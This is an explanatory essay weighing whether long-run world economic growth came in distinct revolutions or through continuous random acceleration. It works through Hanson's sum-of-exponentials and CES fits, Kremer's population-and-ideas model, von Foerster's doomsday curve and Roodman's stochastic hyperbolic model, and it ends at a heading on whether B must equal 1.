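# Revolutions or continuous acceleration: which account of long-run economic growth deserves the higher prior?

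## What is being compared, and where did the dispute begin?

Economic output grows far faster today than it did twelve thousand years ago, and there are two competing explanations. Under the jump hypothesis, the process driving growth changed in a few distinct episodes, chiefly the agricultural and industrial revolutions, each short compared with the period before it. Under the continuous hypothesis, a single stable but random process of acceleration produced the whole record, and the revolutions are names people later gave to periods of especially fast growth. Because the data for most of the record are poor, which hypothesis we should favor depends a good deal on the prior probability each deserves.

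### Output, growth rates and doublings

World product, also called gross world product, is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for differences in prices. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put it at $74 trillion for 2019 in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. His figure for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a common estimate of bare subsistence. Most early figures are likewise population estimates converted into dollars, because until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence. Extra output supported a larger population, which economists call a Malthusian economy, so growth in world product was mostly population growth.

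A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year, and here it refers to total output or population unless marked "per person". The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current rate. World product doubled in the 19 years to 2019, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year. The full rise from $1.6 billion to $74 trillion took between fifteen and sixteen doublings. If they had been evenly spaced, each would have taken nearly 800 years.

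In exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant, so each doubling takes the same time. A quantity of 100 that grows at 2% a year reaches 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. In hyperbolic growth, the rate itself rises as a power of the quantity's size. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to the size, so a quantity that grows at 1% a year when it is 100 grows at 2% when it reaches 200 and 4% when it reaches 400. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The doubling times keep halving and add up to 100 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite quantity.

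In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. It predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have chosen partly for amusement. Population growth peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since fallen by half. The formula fitted past data very well, but its forecast went wrong within a decade.

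Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, listed the historical doublings in a blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong that leave out an allowance for new kinds of goods. The first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years. The next ones took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, after which the doubling time lengthened again to 20 years and more. A constant growth rate could not produce that sequence, and a pure hyperbola has trouble with the two consecutive 40-year doublings and the slowdown at the end. An explanation has to add either randomness or a change of regime, and the two hypotheses differ over which.

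The agricultural (or Neolithic) revolution was the change from foraging to growing crops and keeping animals. It began around ten thousand years ago, independently in several parts of the world, and took millennia to spread. Land feeds many more people when it is farmed than when people only hunt and gather on it. The industrial revolution began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, with steam power, mechanised cotton spinning and cheaper iron. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, treats steam power as its defining technology. Industrialisation then spread to the rest of Europe, North America and eventually most of the world. Output came to grow faster than population, and incomes per person rose well above subsistence.

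### Priors and Bayes' rule

A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence in question. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

Suppose someone starts out thinking the jump hypothesis twice as probable as the continuous one, and then meets data that are three times as probable under the continuous hypothesis. The sum is

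2/1 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The odds are now two to three, so the jump hypothesis has a probability of 40% if these are the only two candidates.

If the data are so unreliable that both hypotheses make them about equally probable, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and someone who starts with odds of two to one ends with about the same odds. The data on world population before 1500 are roughly this unreliable, which is why a dispute about old population figures turned so quickly into one about priors. A prior can still include knowledge of how farms, factories or other technologies develop, as long as nobody counts the growth figures twice.

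### The exchange of 2020

Michael Kremer had already argued in 1993 that growth sped up because larger populations have more ideas. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had described history as a succession of separate growth modes. Roodman added randomness to the hyperbolic account and worked out the mathematics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (June 2020).

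On 2 September 2020, Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford published *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He had written nearly all of it before Roodman's work came out. The paper challenged what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which holds that from at least the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. Garfinkel went through several datasets, some of them archaeological, and found very little support for it. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he saw almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he judged a one-off transition "at least as consistent with the evidence". He thought most of the premodern figures were extremely unreliable,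 so his conclusion was largely that we don't know.

Christiano, who had commented on an earlier draft, replied under the essay. He agreed that the population estimate for the year 1 might well be wrong by a factor of two, and that an error of that size would ruin any inference about how growth changed between then and 1500. But he denied that this helped the case for jumps. If the bad data is thrown out, he argued, everyone has to rely on their priors, and he could not see why "X changes in 2 discontinuous jumps" should have a higher prior than a continuous but random increase.

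Two claims stand behind that remark, and either could be true without the other.

He claims that a model with three exponential eras is less simple than a model of continuous acceleration because it has more free parameters. It needs a growth rate for each era and something to determine when one era gives way to the next. Nobody knows these values in advance, so the model's probability must be spread over many possible versions, and each gets little.

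Christiano claims that people take the jump hypothesis seriously only because of a folk sense that the two revolutions were discrete changes. Since Garfinkel had dismissed the old population figures as guesswork, Christiano thinks he could not then rely on another kind of guesswork to put forward the hypothesis he prefers.

To give continuous acceleration a clearly higher prior, Christiano needs two claims, or something close to both. The first is that historians' accounts of revolutions are weak evidence, and the second is that a more complex hypothesis deserves a lower prior. If the accounts are good evidence, the jump hypothesis can come out ahead despite being more complex. If they are worthless but complexity carries no penalty, the two hypotheses may have equal priors.

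Garfinkel called the criticism good and fair. He had begun with some sympathy for jumps because they match the stories economic historians tell, though he admitted that the evidence for those stories was far from great and that historians disagree about much of it. He also had the impression that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grow by quite different means. In a later addendum he made a fuller case for a transition and said he leaned towards it, but he never claimed that it had a large advantage. Without good long-run data, he wrote, the two views were "at least comparably plausible". His critic saw a clear edge for continuity rather than something near a tie, so the two men disagreed less than it first seems.

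Roodman mostly sided with Christiano and had two complaints about how Garfinkel had framed the test. One concerned the exponent B in the formula s × y^B for the growth rate, where y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. Garfinkel had concentrated on B = 1, where the growth rate is strictly proportional to the size of the economy. But any B above zero gives ever shorter doubling times and infinite output at a finite date, and Roodman's own estimate was about 0.55. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before if B = 1 and about 68% as long if B = 0.55, so growth still accelerates at the lower value, but more gently. Evidence against strict proportionality may therefore not count against this milder version.

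The other complaint was that Garfinkel had no explicit model of the errors. Any curve will "fit" a series if the errors can take any form, so without such a model the data don't favour one hypothesis in any exact sense, and there is no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule. Garfinkel accepted both points.

However, even Roodman, whose model is the standard example of continuous random growth, said that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", because his model had accounted poorly for the growth of the early nineteenth century.

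The question remains open. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) listed work by Roodman, Garfinkel and Hanson but offered no considered view, although its crude plot showed the industrial revolution almost exactly on trend. *A note on historical economic growth*, a later essay on the blog Cold Takes, allowed for accelerating growth in some periods and distinct growth modes in others.

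### What "discontinuous" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word in Christiano's sentence, which can refer to three different things.

It can mean a sudden jump in output, such as world product doubling between one harvest and the next. Nobody in the dispute believes this happened. Garfinkel's transition takes a few centuries, and a sum of exponentials like Hanson's is a smooth curve.

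A "revolution" can also mean a fast change in the growth rate. Output rises without a break, but after millennia of growth near, say, 0.1% a year, the rate rises to 2% within two centuries. The doubling time falls from about 700 years to 35. Whether that is fast depends on how time is measured. Two centuries are brief beside ten thousand years of farming, but Christiano prefers to count in doublings. By that count, he wrote in *Hyperbolic growth*, about half of history belongs to the rapid acceleration around the two revolutions. On this measure, those periods are hard to describe as brief interruptions.

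A revolution can also mean a change in the causes of growth. Garfinkel suggested that human evolution may have driven most growth among foragers, while farming economies grew by clearing land, spreading crops and acquiring draft animals, and organised research mattered only in the industrial era. In a statistical model, such a change would appear as a structural break, a date at which the model's parameters change.

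A change in the causes of growth and a fast change in its rate can occur separately. A new source of growth could replace an old one so gradually that no graph would show a bend, and a run of lucky inventions could double the growth rate within a century while the underlying process stayed the same. The jump hypothesis requires both a changed process and a short episode in which it changed. The continuous hypothesis rules out only a changed process and allows fast stretches, so a sharp bend in a graph of world product is not enough by itself to show which hypothesis is right.

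### The hypotheses on the jump side

The jump hypothesis is really a family, and its members disagree about what growth looked like between the revolutions.

Garfinkel mainly defended the version with a single phase transition around industrialisation. In this version, a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one within a fairly short time because some barrier to growth fell, the economy passed a tipping point, or a new feedback loop started. It leaves open what happened before 1500 and does not require a jump at the start of farming.

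A second possibility is that growth follows three S-curves. In each, a breakthrough raises the growth rate, the gains gradually run out, and growth slows until the next breakthrough. Garfinkel called this a fairly common narrative about the two earlier eras. One commenter extended it to the present, arguing that industrial growth will fade too if the supply of transformative inventions is finite and people have already made most of them.

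Among the non-hyperbolic possibilities, Garfinkel found a less orderly one most likely. In this account, growth within each era went through surges, setbacks and long flat stretches that no simple curve could capture, but each type of economy had a rough limit on how fast it could grow, and the revolutions raised that limit. This fits his broader suspicion that no single equation with a few stable parameters could describe ten thousand years of such varied history.

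It is also very hard to test. Almost any series that stays under the ceiling is compatible with it, so it gives no particular series much probability. Christiano objected that positing revolutions without predicting their form leaves only the view that acceleration sometimes happens and may happen again, which is close to his own. Garfinkel agreed that the richer stories imply more ignorance, but thought the ignorance might be justified.

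Hanson's version is the most definite, with three exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own constant growth rate. Garfinkel called it the neatest alternative to hyperbolic growth. Christiano chose it as the model to argue against, presumably because its specific numbers make it testable, and said that it fits the record after 1500 terribly. Garfinkel answered that a transition spread over several centuries and many countries had no reason to look like the sum of two exponentials. That answer supports the idea of a transition, but it means giving up Hanson's formula for the centuries in which the figures are least unreliable.

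## How does the model of separate growth modes work?

Hanson's formula describes a small, fast-growing economy inside a large, slow-growing one, each growing at its own constant rate. Suppose the old sector produces 99 units a year and grows by 0.1% annually, while the new one produces 1 unit and grows by 2%. Total output at first grows by about 0.12% a year, so the new sector is hardly noticeable in the total. The new sector reaches 10% of output after about 130 years, overtakes the old one after about 240, and reaches 90% after about 360, so the changeover from 10% to 90% takes roughly 230 years.

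The growth rate of the total is the average of the two sectors' rates, weighted by their shares. It is 0.29% when the new sector has a tenth of output, 1.05% when it has half and 1.81% when it has nine tenths. Neither sector's rate changes, and the curve has no kink. Whether the changeover counts as a jump depends on the time scale. The old economy needed almost 700 years to double, and the changeover lasts a third of that time. But over the same period total output rises from about 125 units to about 1,420, which is three and a half doublings. Someone who measures history in doublings, as Christiano does, would call the changeover long.

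The two growth rates determine how long the changeover takes. The ratio of new output to old rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, and it grows at a rate d, the difference between the two rates, so the changeover takes ln 81 / d years, or about 4.4/d. When the new mode is far faster than the old, this is a little over six of the new mode's doubling times. A plain sum of two exponentials fixes the changeover at this length, which caused Hanson difficulty when he modeled the industrial revolution.

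### The data

The figures below come from Hanson's May 2000 revision of the paper. His December 2000 version keeps the same structure, but its abstract gives the doubling time of a possible next mode in days, while the May text gives it in weeks.

Most of his series comes from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998), which multiplies world population by income per head. De Long took his population figures from Kremer and said that nearly all other authorities agreed with them, though agreement does not make them correct. He estimated incomes before 1820 from population growth, using a relation found in later data. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. His early incomes therefore depend on the population figures too.

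Hanson replaced De Long's three estimates for dates before 10,000 BCE, which came from a single 1960 article, with two newer ones. These put the population at about 10,000 around two million BCE, and at half a million at some time between one million and 500,000 BCE, which he dated to 750,000 BCE. This gave him 54 data points, concentrated towards the present. De Long's table has twelve entries for the ten thousand years before the year 1 and fifteen for 1920 to 2000.

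The model's account of the hunting era therefore depends on three population estimates, Hanson's two and the usual 4 million people in 10,000 BCE. An exponential curve through the earliest and latest estimates gives about 430,000 people in 750,000 BCE, close to Hanson's half million. But Hanson could have dated that estimate anywhere in a period over which the curve more than quadruples, so the figures are compatible with steady growth among foragers but barely test it.

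In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study output over so long a span. Roodman himself started at 10,000 BCE because the earlier numbers are especially conjectural and because, before language, a new technique may have spread no faster than its inventors' descendants.

De Long's preferred series, the one Hanson used, also has a break at 1800 built into it. Standard estimates value past output at recent prices, without adjusting for the many goods that did not yet exist. De Long estimated that about three quarters of world spending now goes on goods nobody could buy in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" added a further fourfold rise in output per head since that year. Spread over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before. The adjustment makes annual growth in world product rise from 0.6% in 1750–1800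 to 1.4% in 1800–1850, rather than to about 0.75%.

The programmer Hal Finney noticed the problem when Hanson circulated a draft. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Finney (2000) was alarmed to find such a factor in the data and wondered how meaningful estimates of world product over millennia could be. The tables he quoted show that the draft started at one million BCE and used five exponentials, two of them for the hunting era. With the new prehistoric figures in the May text, one hunting mode is enough, while the results for farming and industry are almost the same. The number of prehistoric modes seems to depend on a few guesses about population.

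### Adding up exponentials

Hanson first tried a plain sum, in which each mode has a starting level A and a constant growth rate g:

W(t) = A₁e^(g₁t) + A₂e^(g₂t) + A₃e^(g₃t) + A₄e^(g₄t).

He chose the values that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of world product. With logarithms, a 20% error counts equally in 5000 BCE and in 1990, even though the economy was thousands of times larger by 1990.

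Three of the four terms clearly correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The hunting term doubles every 230,000 years. The farming term doubles every 860 years and becomes the largest in about 4700 BCE. The industry term doubles every 15 years and becomes the largest in 1903. The fourth term doubles every 58 years and is the largest from 1730 to 1903, between farming and industry. Hanson could not say what it represented. He thought it was there only because the real transition was slower than a sum of the farming and industry terms allows. The arithmetic of the two-sector example supports this, since a direct changeover from farming to a mode with a 15-year doubling time would last less than a century. The fit was visibly much worse when he left the fourth term out.

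Hanson found the 58-year mode by fitting a curve. It could be called an early industrial or commercial era, but nobody had proposed such an era beforehand. If every slow transition can have its own extra mode, a sum of exponentials can fit almost any accelerating series, including one that accelerates continuously.

Hanson reports an average percentage error of 1.8% for the four-term sum, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. De Long's world product only doubles between 400 BCE and 1300 CE, while a mode with an 860-year doubling time nearly quadruples, so the four-term curve must miss at least one of those dates by roughly a third. The 1.8% can therefore hardly be the ordinary distance between curve and data. Hanson does not define the measure, but it seems likely to be the average of the squared errors he was minimising. In that case the four-term sum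 typically misses by about 13% and the hyperbola by over 30%, so the sum still fits much better.

### Slow and fast transitions

To get rid of the unexplained mode, Hanson replaced the sum with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form, which economists normally use to describe how easily one input can replace another:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

Here x and y are the old and new modes, and the power a sets the speed of the transition. When a = 1, the formula is again the plain sum. When a is very large, C is almost equal to the larger of x and y, so the economy switches almost at once to the faster mode. As a approaches 0, the transition takes ever longer, and the combined growth rate approaches the average of the two modes' rates. Hanson writes that at a = 0 the formula becomes x × y and the two rates add up, which is not strictly correct, but he is right that the transition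 never finishes.

The growth rate of C is again a weighted average of the two modes' rates, but the weights are now proportional to x^a and y^a. The faster mode's weight rises from one-tenth to nine-tenths in about 4.4/(a × d) years. In the two-sector example, this takes about 230 years if a = 1, 460 if a = 0.5 and 115 if a = 2.

With this extra control, Hanson needed only three modes. He combined hunting with farming, then combined the result with industry, and the average error was 1.7%.

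| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Dominant from, sum | Doubling time, CES | Dominant from, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The power is 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for industrialisation. Hanson took a value above 1 to mean that the new mode replaced the old one. This makes sense for farming, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. A value below 1 suggests that the two modes helped each other. Better farming released workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

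With these values, the formula for the length of a transition gives about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 for industry, which would run from the first decade of the nineteenth century to the 2230s. If hunting economies did need 224,000 years to double, the farming transition took about 1% of that time and was a jump by any reasonable standard. The industrial transition takes nearly half of farming's doubling time, and it looks much longer still when measured in doublings. Hanson estimates that by 2000 industry had already lifted world product more than nine doublings above where the earlier modes alone would have left it, compared with 7.6 for farming, and industry was not yet dominant. By this measure, the industrial revolution in the version he prefers is more like the longest era than a short break between two eras.

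### What the fit leaves unexplained

The date of 2020 is strange. Finney, whose draft had 2019, at first took it for a misprint and asked whether agriculture could really still outweigh industry. Hanson replied that the labels should not be taken literally, because much of the non-farming economy must still belong to the "old" mode. He looked for something that had been growing at the new mode's speed long before total output did, and found scientific journals. Their number had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He therefore cautiously suggested that the new mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, which would explain how a fast-growing sector could be hidden inside a slow-growing economy. But other measures of science grew at other speeds. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American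 engineers every 10, so it is easy to find a measure that matches the new mode's speed.

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11% a year, far above anything the world economy has sustained. In the model, growth is still at ordinary rates only because the transition is unfinished, so growth should keep rising. By the CES formula, world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's series it doubled. Adjusting for new goods at De Long's rate would raise that to about 2.3-fold, close to the 2.4-fold rise that a constant 15-year doubling time implies. The version with the puzzling extra mode has so far forecast better than the one Hanson preferred.

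His own test supports the same conclusion. He refitted both models using only the data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much world product would grow in the next hundred years. The sum predicted a factor of 35, and the actual factor was 37. The CES version predicted 22, mainly because it now dated industry's dominance to about 2060. Its estimate of the new doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. The sum's success is real but somewhat exaggerated, because De Long's allowance for new goods contributes about a factor of two to the 37 and grows at the same steady pace before and after 1900.

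Both models have eight free parameters. Each of the four exponentials in the sum has a level and a rate, while the CES version has three levels, three rates and two powers. A hyperbola has only a scale, an exponent and the date at which it reaches infinity. A curve with eight free parameters ought to fit better than one with three, however much the extra flexibility should lower its prior probability.

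A more serious weakness is that the model does not account for random error. Hanson noted that the main errors seem to come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so the data stay above the curve for centuries and then below it for centuries. Minimising squared errors finds the best-fitting curve but, like Garfinkel's test, gives no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule. Hanson's model also fit better than a hyperbola, but a hyperbola does not fairly represent the continuous hypothesis, which predicts large random departures from any smooth curve.

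Leaving out randomness also commits the model to the view that shocks have no lasting effect on growth. World product in Hanson's formula depends only on the date, so a plague can push output below the curve for a while but can't move the curve. The Black Death therefore could not have hastened or delayed the industrial revolution. Hanson more or less accepts this. On his reading, only a handful of the economy's thousands of large changes were fundamental, and the rest were either mostly irrelevant or bound to happen in some form at about that time. Few historians would agree, and the model's close fit to 54 uncertain numbers is weak evidence for this view.

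### Where a new mode comes from

An exponential curve shrinks as it goes back in time but never reaches zero. Roodman objected that, read literally, the model implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become noticeable. He pointed out that a sum of exponentials follows from a simple system of equations in which each sector feeds only its own growth, but that Hanson had not used this to justify the model.

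Going back in time, the literal reading of the four-term sum stops making sense once a mode's output falls below that of a single person at subsistence. This happens around 24,000 BCE for farming and in the early fifteenth century for the 15-year industrial mode. Before those dates, the formula describes a fraction of one farmer or industrial worker. Hanson could cut the curves off there without noticeably changing the fit, so the implication that industry already existed in some tiny amount among apes does little damage to the model. But he would then need to explain what started each mode and why it started when it did, and the formula includes nothing about either.

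Hanson's own explanation is that each mode has a minimum scale. A faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, population density or level of technology. In a variant that involves chance, a larger economy makes more attempts to find the next mode, so it still tends to find that mode at about a certain size. This would produce a staircase on a graph of growth rates against world product, and Hanson thought the actual data looked roughly like one.

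This repairs the model by making it more like the hyperbolic account, in which growth also depends on the size of the economy. Hanson's view remains distinct because the growth rate rises in a few large steps and stays nearly constant between them. If there were many small steps at random intervals, the result would be hard to tell apart from continuous acceleration.

He defended that constancy in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum. He argued that a large system with many parts tends to improve smoothly, because even a spectacular gain in one part does little for the whole, and that the world economy has more parts than any other system people have made. Within an era, innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a bigger economy explores more ideas, which speeds it up. This is a decent reason to expect smooth growth, but smooth growth is equally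 consistent with the continuous hypothesis. It is a weaker reason to expect a constant rate, which requires the two forces to cancel almost exactly for thousands of years.

The essay also gives Hanson's clearest standard for a sudden change, which is that each switch took much less time than the previous economy needed to double. He allows a few millennia for the switch to farming, when the previous doubling time was a quarter of a million years, and a few centuries for the switch to industry, when it was 900 years. The switch to farming easily meets the standard, but the switch to industry meets it less clearly, since his own CES fit implies that it took 430 years, which is not much less than 900.

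In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared the model with archaeological evidence. Many researchers had described a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which does not fit his three modes. He expected growth to have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until the farming mode was near its full growth rate about 5,000 years ago, much as growth accelerated between 1600 and 1900. He welcomed reports that hunters in South Africa had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan held objects typical of much later sites.

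That forecast assumes that the change to farming was about as gradual, for its era, as the change to industry. His 2000 paper had instead found a sharp transition to farming and a smooth one to industry. Stretching the industrial transition in proportion to the hunters' doubling time gives a transition to farming of about 105,000 years, close to the span in the blog post, whereas his fitted power for farming gives one of 2,400 years. The finds count against a sudden leap 50,000 years ago, but we would also expect early, gradual beginnings if growth had been accelerating continuously.

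## How does the model of continuous random acceleration work?

In Hanson's formula, world product depends only on the date. The continuous hypothesis makes growth depend on how large the population or the economy already is:

growth rate = s × y^B.

Here y is again the size and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as y rises, even if no new era begins.

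### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) applied this equation to world population. Biologists usually assume instead that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. *Doomsday* suggested that people might be an exception. Because people communicate, they can join forces against nature, so larger numbers might help them more than crowding hurts them.

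The equation has the solution

y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B),

where t is the current date and T is the date at which y becomes infinite. The growth rate at any moment is 1/(B(T − t)), so it depends only on B and the time left.

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They estimated B at about 1.01 and T at 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. The population estimates typically lay within 7% of the curve. As a joke, they took the decimals in T literally, which gave a date of Friday, 13 November 2026.

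Population growth began to slow in 1968, but the curve stayed close to the actual population for longer than this suggests, because population had risen above the curve in the 1960s. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. After that it quickly fell far below. The formula gives about 23 billion people for 2019, when the actual population was 7.6 billion.

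### Why more people should mean faster growth

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) offers an economic explanation for the curve by combining two older ideas. The first is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. The second is that ideas can't be used up. A second farmer can copy a better plough without taking it from the first, and inventing it takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a million. A world with twice as many people therefore gets twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. In the simplest version, technology grows at the rate g × p, where p is population and g is the average person's inventiveness.

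The second idea is that the economy is Malthusian. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Kremer writes output as A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and α is about two thirds. Income per person is then A divided by the cube root of p. If income always returns to the same level near subsistence, p has to rise as the cube of A, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Population therefore grows at a rate of 3 × g × p, which is proportional to its size, so B is exactly 1.

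The argument applies to the world as a whole, or to any region cut off from the rest. Belgium can be richer than a more populous country because it uses inventions from everywhere. Kremer compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change. This supports the mechanism without relying on the long population series, but there are only a few such societies, and they differed in many ways besides size.

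The theory implies B = 1 only if progress does not get harder as technology advances. If doubling the level of technology makes each further 1% improvement twice as hard to find, Kremer's equations give B = 2/3. If it makes each improvement about two and a half times as hard, B falls to 0.55. B reaches zero only if improvements become eight times as hard, because doubling technology also supports eight times as many people to look for them. The theory is therefore a strong reason to expect some acceleration, but a much weaker reason to expect any particular amount.

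Kremer's fuller model also explains why population stopped following the curve. Populations can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, population growth can't absorb all the gains and income per person rises. Richer families eventually have fewer children, and population growth falls. In this account, the escape from subsistence and the later fall in birth rates can both happen without any change in the process that produces ideas. This helps the continuous hypothesis, since rising incomes are a large part of what people mean by the industrial revolution. However, Kremer took the fall in birth rates from other research on families rather than deriving it from the theory of ideas.

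### What Kremer estimated

Kremer tested the theory on population estimates from one million BCE to 1990. In his simplest regression, each extra billion people is associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, and growth is near zero when population is near zero, as strict proportionality requires. Roodman reports that when Kremer estimated the exponent on population rather than fixing it at 1, he got 1.03, or 1.22 (standard error 0.11) if the series stops in 1960.

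The simple regression provides little information about ancient growth. It minimises errors in percentage points, so even a large proportional error hardly affects the fit when the growth rate is tiny. At 0.52 points per billion people, the regression predicts that the population of 5 million in 5000 BCE would grow by 0.0026% a year. Kremer's own table gives 0.034% for the next thousand years, about thirteen times as much.

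A lower exponent would narrow that gap. Between that millennium and the 1960s, population rose about 600-fold and its growth rate about 60-fold, which implies a B of roughly 0.64. But starting from 10,000 BCE gives 0.92, because the table shows much slower growth over the next five thousand years. This estimate of B therefore depends heavily on which early guess we start from.

### An example with B = 0.55

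Roodman estimates the exponent at 0.55, which means each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68% as long.

Suppose an economy takes 1,000 years to double. The next five doublings take about 683, 467, 319, 218 and 149 years. After ten doublings the economy is about a thousand times larger, and the next doubling takes 22 years. Its growth has sped up from a pace typical of the ancient world to a modern one, with no change in the rule or its constants.

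All the remaining doublings, however many there are, fit within 1/(1 − 0.683), or about 3.2, times the current doubling time. In the example, this total is 3,155 years. The table gives the total for other values of B.

| B | Growth rate after one doubling | Length of the next doubling | All remaining doublings, in current doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 100% | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.07 times higher | 93% | 15 |
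| 0.55 | 1.46 times higher | 68% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 times higher | 50% | 2 |

If B is 0.1, growth over a few doublings is nearly exponential, and it would take a long and accurate record to tell the two apart.

### Adding chance

A smooth hyperbola cannot represent a shock like the Black Death. The simplest way to add randomness is to let the data scatter around a fixed curve, as Hanson's model does, but then a plague has no lasting effect.

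If growth depends on size, a shock to output also changes the growth rate. Suppose an economy is growing by 0.1% a year, B is 0.55, and a plague destroys a fifth of output. The growth rate falls by about 12%, and the economy reaches every later level of output about 240 years late. If it had been growing by 2% a year, the delay would be only 12 years. Early luck, good or bad, therefore strongly affects when growth takes off.

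Kremer's regressions partly allow for this, because they use the population at each date to explain growth until the next. But they treat everything random that happens between the two dates as one error. Roodman pointed out that this is inconsistent. A lucky first five years enlarges the economy, which raises growth in the next five, so a rule for five-year steps can't hold in the same form for ten-year steps. The problem is serious because the gaps between dates in the record range from nine years to five thousand.

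Roodman's solution, in the paper he wrote in 2020 and posted on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, was to let shocks arrive at every instant. He borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists use it for share prices and interest rates. Over a short time, his model amounts to

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + a random shock,

where the typical size of the shock is σ × y^(B/2). The model has four parameters. The estimates below are for world product since 10,000 BCE, measured in billions of 1990 dollars.

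| Parameter | What it does | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Sets how much growth comes from reinvesting output | 0.000147 | 0.000058 |
| B | Sets how fast that growth rises with the size of the economy | 0.552 | 0.049 |
| δ | Adds a constant gain or loss, such as forgotten skills | −0.000034 | 0.000127 |
| σ | Sets the size of the random shocks | 0.0046 | 0.0009 |

With these values, expected growth in 10,000 BCE is about 0.016% a year, and a typical yearly shock is half a percentage point. Over any one century, the shocks affect output much more than the trend does, and the trend has the larger effect only over a thousand years or more. For 1700, the model gives expected growth of 0.4% a year and a typical yearly shock of 2.4 percentage points.

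For 2019, the model gives expected growth of about 7% with shocks of 10 percentage points, which is clearly wrong. In Roodman's series, world product has grown by less than 7.5% in every year since 1950 and has shrunk only once, by under 1%. He tied the size of the shocks to B because this makes the equation solvable, and he warned that this choice might misstate how random history has been. It greatly overstates how random growth has been in recent decades.

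In this model, feedback runs through output as well as population. In a post explaining the paper, Roodman describes an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If reinvestment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each is twice as productive. Reinvestment also quadruples, so in the next generation all four triple and output rises ninefold. Growth can therefore keep accelerating after an economy stops being Malthusian, as long as some of its output goes into better technology.

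### Fitting the model

Given values for its four parameters and world product at one date, the model produces a probability distribution for world product at the next date. Roodman searched for the parameter values that made the actual figures most probable across all 35 steps in the series. He gave the least certain ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. After 1950 he used only one figure per decade, plus 2019, because short-term ups and downs in the yearly data might hide the longer trend.

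This produced the B of 0.55. Roodman got values between 0.43 and 0.63 when he included different years. When he simulated history from 10,000 BCE using the preferred estimates, actual world product stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. But output exploded before 3000 BCE in one simulation and still had not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

The method also gives the likelihood needed to apply Bayes' rule, which Hanson and Garfinkel did not have. Roodman used it to compare his model with one in which the underlying growth rate stays constant, and the historical record was more than ten trillion times as probable under his model. But nobody in this dispute believes the growth rate has been constant since 10,000 BCE. Roodman did not fit a random version of the jump hypothesis, so we still lack a comparison of how well the two disputed accounts fit the record.

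### Does B have to equal 1?

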